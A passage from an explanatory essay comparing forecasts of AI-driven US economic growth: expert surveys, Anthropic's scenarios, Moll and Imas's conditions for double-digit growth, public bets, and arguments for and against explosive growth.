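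People at AI companies expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggests in an essay that it could reach 30% a year or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but two doublings in a decade require only about 15% a year. Elon Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, according to Imas.

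### Surveys of economists and AI experts

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, asked for the average annual growth in inflation-adjusted US GDP over two five-year periods, one ending at the start of 2030 and the other at the start of 2050. Respondents gave their actual expectations, then answered again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

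In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described what AI could do and that adoption might lag behind.

| Median forecast of annual growth | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
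|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2030, actual expectation | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| To 2030, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| To 2050, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| To 2050, rapid progress, one-in-ten high outcome | 7.0% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% |

No group's median forecast comes close to explosive growth, even among outcomes given a one-in-ten chance. But about a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% growth or more for the late 2040s under rapid progress.

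Economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 10%. In a separate panel that answered the same questions in February 2026, the median economist gave it 20% but forecast only slightly different growth if it happened. Those probabilities are probably out of date, since Moll and Imas wrote in September that an explosion in AI capabilities was already under way. The growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are probably less outdated, because they are conditional on rapid AI progress.

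Economists most often gave slow and uneven adoption as their reason for expecting modest growth. They also cited ageing populations, political instability, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the survey, adds in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that several doubted a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. A shortage of buyers was not a common reason, though one economist who thought growth could not stay above about 20% mentioned people's capacity to consume, along with natural resources and politics.

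Slow adoption can't fully explain the low forecasts. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050, up from about 3% in 2024. Yet the median growth forecasts imply an economy only 25% larger in 2050 than economists otherwise expect. Together, these medians imply that AI could assist with most work and still add fairly little to output, though they come from different questions, so perhaps few economists hold both views.

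### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

Cunningham concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues found the opposite when they broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Disagreement about how much growth a given scenario would bring accounted for 16% of the variation, while disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from individual economists' uncertainty.

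This result depends heavily on how little forecast growth differed between scenarios. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% in this analysis, which reduced the influence of anyone expecting explosive growth.

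Cunningham compared published forecasts, and those of Acemoglu and GATE make very different assumptions about what AI can do. Both conclusions may therefore be right about the groups they describe. Economists mostly disagree with each other about economics, while the gap between Acemoglu's and GATE's forecasts comes much more from their assumptions about AI.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute paper, shows how growth changes with different assumptions about AI. It varies how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it saves on each task, and whether it replaces or assists workers. It assigns no probabilities to the results.

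- **Modest change:** GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and AI adds less than half a point to annual growth.
- **Substantial change:** GDP is 8.3% higher, close to what banks and consultants were forecasting in 2023.
- **Extreme change:** GDP is 32% higher and growing by 15% a year. AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the labour share has fallen from 60% to 45%.

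In all three scenarios, automated research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical tasks still hold research back and new ideas accumulate slowly. The 15% growth comes almost entirely from automating existing office work. Korinek and colleagues think their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

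Growth from automating cognitive work could soon run out. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by between 50% and 125%, depending on how productive displaced workers were in other work. In the extreme scenario, output has already gained 32% by 2030. If AI kept adding 13 percentage points to annual growth, the remaining gains would run out in one to four years. Fast growth would then require capable robots or much faster research, and the model includes neither. The model also rules out a slump in which layoffs reduce sales.

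Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would save. Putting the median answers into the model gave roughly the substantial scenario, or about two extra percentage points of growth a year. But when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median answer was an ordinary 2.4%. The samples differ, but people's forecasts evidently depend heavily on how the question is asked.

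### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They accept that AI is improving explosively. They also show that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth, because once machines can replace workers, a shortage of workers no longer limits what additional machines can produce. But they argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

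1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The spending condition fails if cost disease is strong. Cyberattacks could reduce output even with fast adoption and plenty of buyers.

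The claim that all five must hold is too strong. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% with almost no contribution from research. A few years of double-digit growth would therefore not require an explosion in technology, though sustaining it for longer probably would.

A list like this can also make the outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five conditions had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%. But AI that could automate research could probably automate a lot of other work too, and rapid automation would encourage firms to invest. The conditions would then tend to hold or fail together, which would raise the chance of all five above 17%.

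### Bets on growth

Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho have bet on Moll's view. Under the terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Imas is not a party to the bet. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. That peak must be at least a year old, and only humans count as people.

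At odds of four to one, betting on such growth is attractive to anyone who puts its chance above 20%. MacAskill could think it 30% likely and Moll 10%, and both would be glad to bet even though neither would expect it to happen. The bet is therefore evidence of less disagreement than the size of the stakes suggests.

The bet also wouldn't settle the argument in Moll and Imas's essay. If growth per person reached 12% in 2031, Moll would win the bet but the essay would have been wrong. The same is true of most of Amodei's range of 10 to 15%. Even Anthropic's extreme scenario might fall just short of the bet's threshold, because its 15% is growth in total GDP, and growth per person would be lower if the population grew. The bet also ends in 2033, before the essay's horizon of 2036 to 2041.

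An earlier bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders has a higher threshold and a later deadline. *Explosive Growth Bet* reports that Barnett wins if world output or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by the start of 2043. The energy condition could help detect a boom that official statistics missed.

### The case that explosive growth is possible

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons why AI could speed up growth about tenfold. AI could restore the old feedback loop in which higher output increases the number of workers. The number of AI workers could also grow very quickly. Finally, automating many tasks within a short period would produce a large jump in output.

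Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and slow automation, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. This is a modest conclusion, since the nine obstacles could together make explosive growth unlikely even if none made it impossible. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

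Later work on the GATE model made the economics of rapid growth look more favourable. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, although exceeding 30% requires automating 50 to 70%. Erdil has since said that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. Cunningham quotes him as saying that he expects such growth to take longer and that the model is uncertain.

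In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu cites as precedents that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. Catch-up growth is a weaker precedent than it seems, because those countries could copy existing technology and export to richer customers, and a world economy growing at that rate could do neither. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* adds that 30% growth would be unprecedented even for a country catching up.

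### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the apparent conflict is about dates. Moll and Imas say they make no claim about 2080 or 2100, while Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate runs to 2100. A person could accept both, and Erdil's remark about the next ten years is compatible with Moll and Imas's position.

Different definitions explain some of the remaining disagreement. Growth of 12% in the United States would prove Moll and Imas wrong but fall far short of Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth. Moll and Imas also note that GDP may miss part of what people gain from AI. If free AI tutors made millions of children better educated, technologists might reasonably call that a transformation even if it barely appeared in GDP for years.

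The main factual disagreement is over how quickly AI will take over work across the economy. In the weak-link formula with GATE's elasticity of 0.61, unlimited machine work on 30% of tasks eventually raises output 2.5-fold, if the people who did those tasks move to other work. The growth this adds depends on how long the change takes.

| Time to automate 30% of tasks | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|
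| 5 years | 20% |
| 10 years | 10% |
| 20 years | 5% |
| 45 years | 2% |

The last row uses Comin and Hobijn's average adoption delay. Two people can therefore agree about the eventual gain from AI but disagree about whether growth will be explosive, if one expects AI to spread in five years and the other in twenty. The surveyed economists seem to differ from GATE's projection on the size of the gain as well, since they expected little extra output even after AI was assisting with most working hours.

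### Limits of expert judgement

Nobody has seen an economy in which machines can do most work, so no forecaster has a record of predicting one. Superforecasters have proved accurate on questions about politics and world events. They have no stake in economists' theories, so the similarity of their forecasts to the economists' lends the economists some support. But the superforecasters relied mainly on past growth rates, which are a poor guide if AI changes what determines growth.

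The respondents also largely selected themselves. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and less experienced than those invited, and only two belonged to the group of well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and location changed little, but it can't correct for an unusual interest in AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey displayed past growth prominently, which may have moved the forecasts closer to it.

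Both sides also have a stake in the debate. AI companies need investors to believe in enormous future sales, and Moll and Imas suspect that some technologists engage in motivated reasoning or assume that the rest of the economy will change as fast as their own workplace. Erdil and Besiroglu later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate ordinary work. On the other side, Moll stands to lose $40,000 if growth explodes by 2033, and economists who have published low forecasts have reputations to protect.
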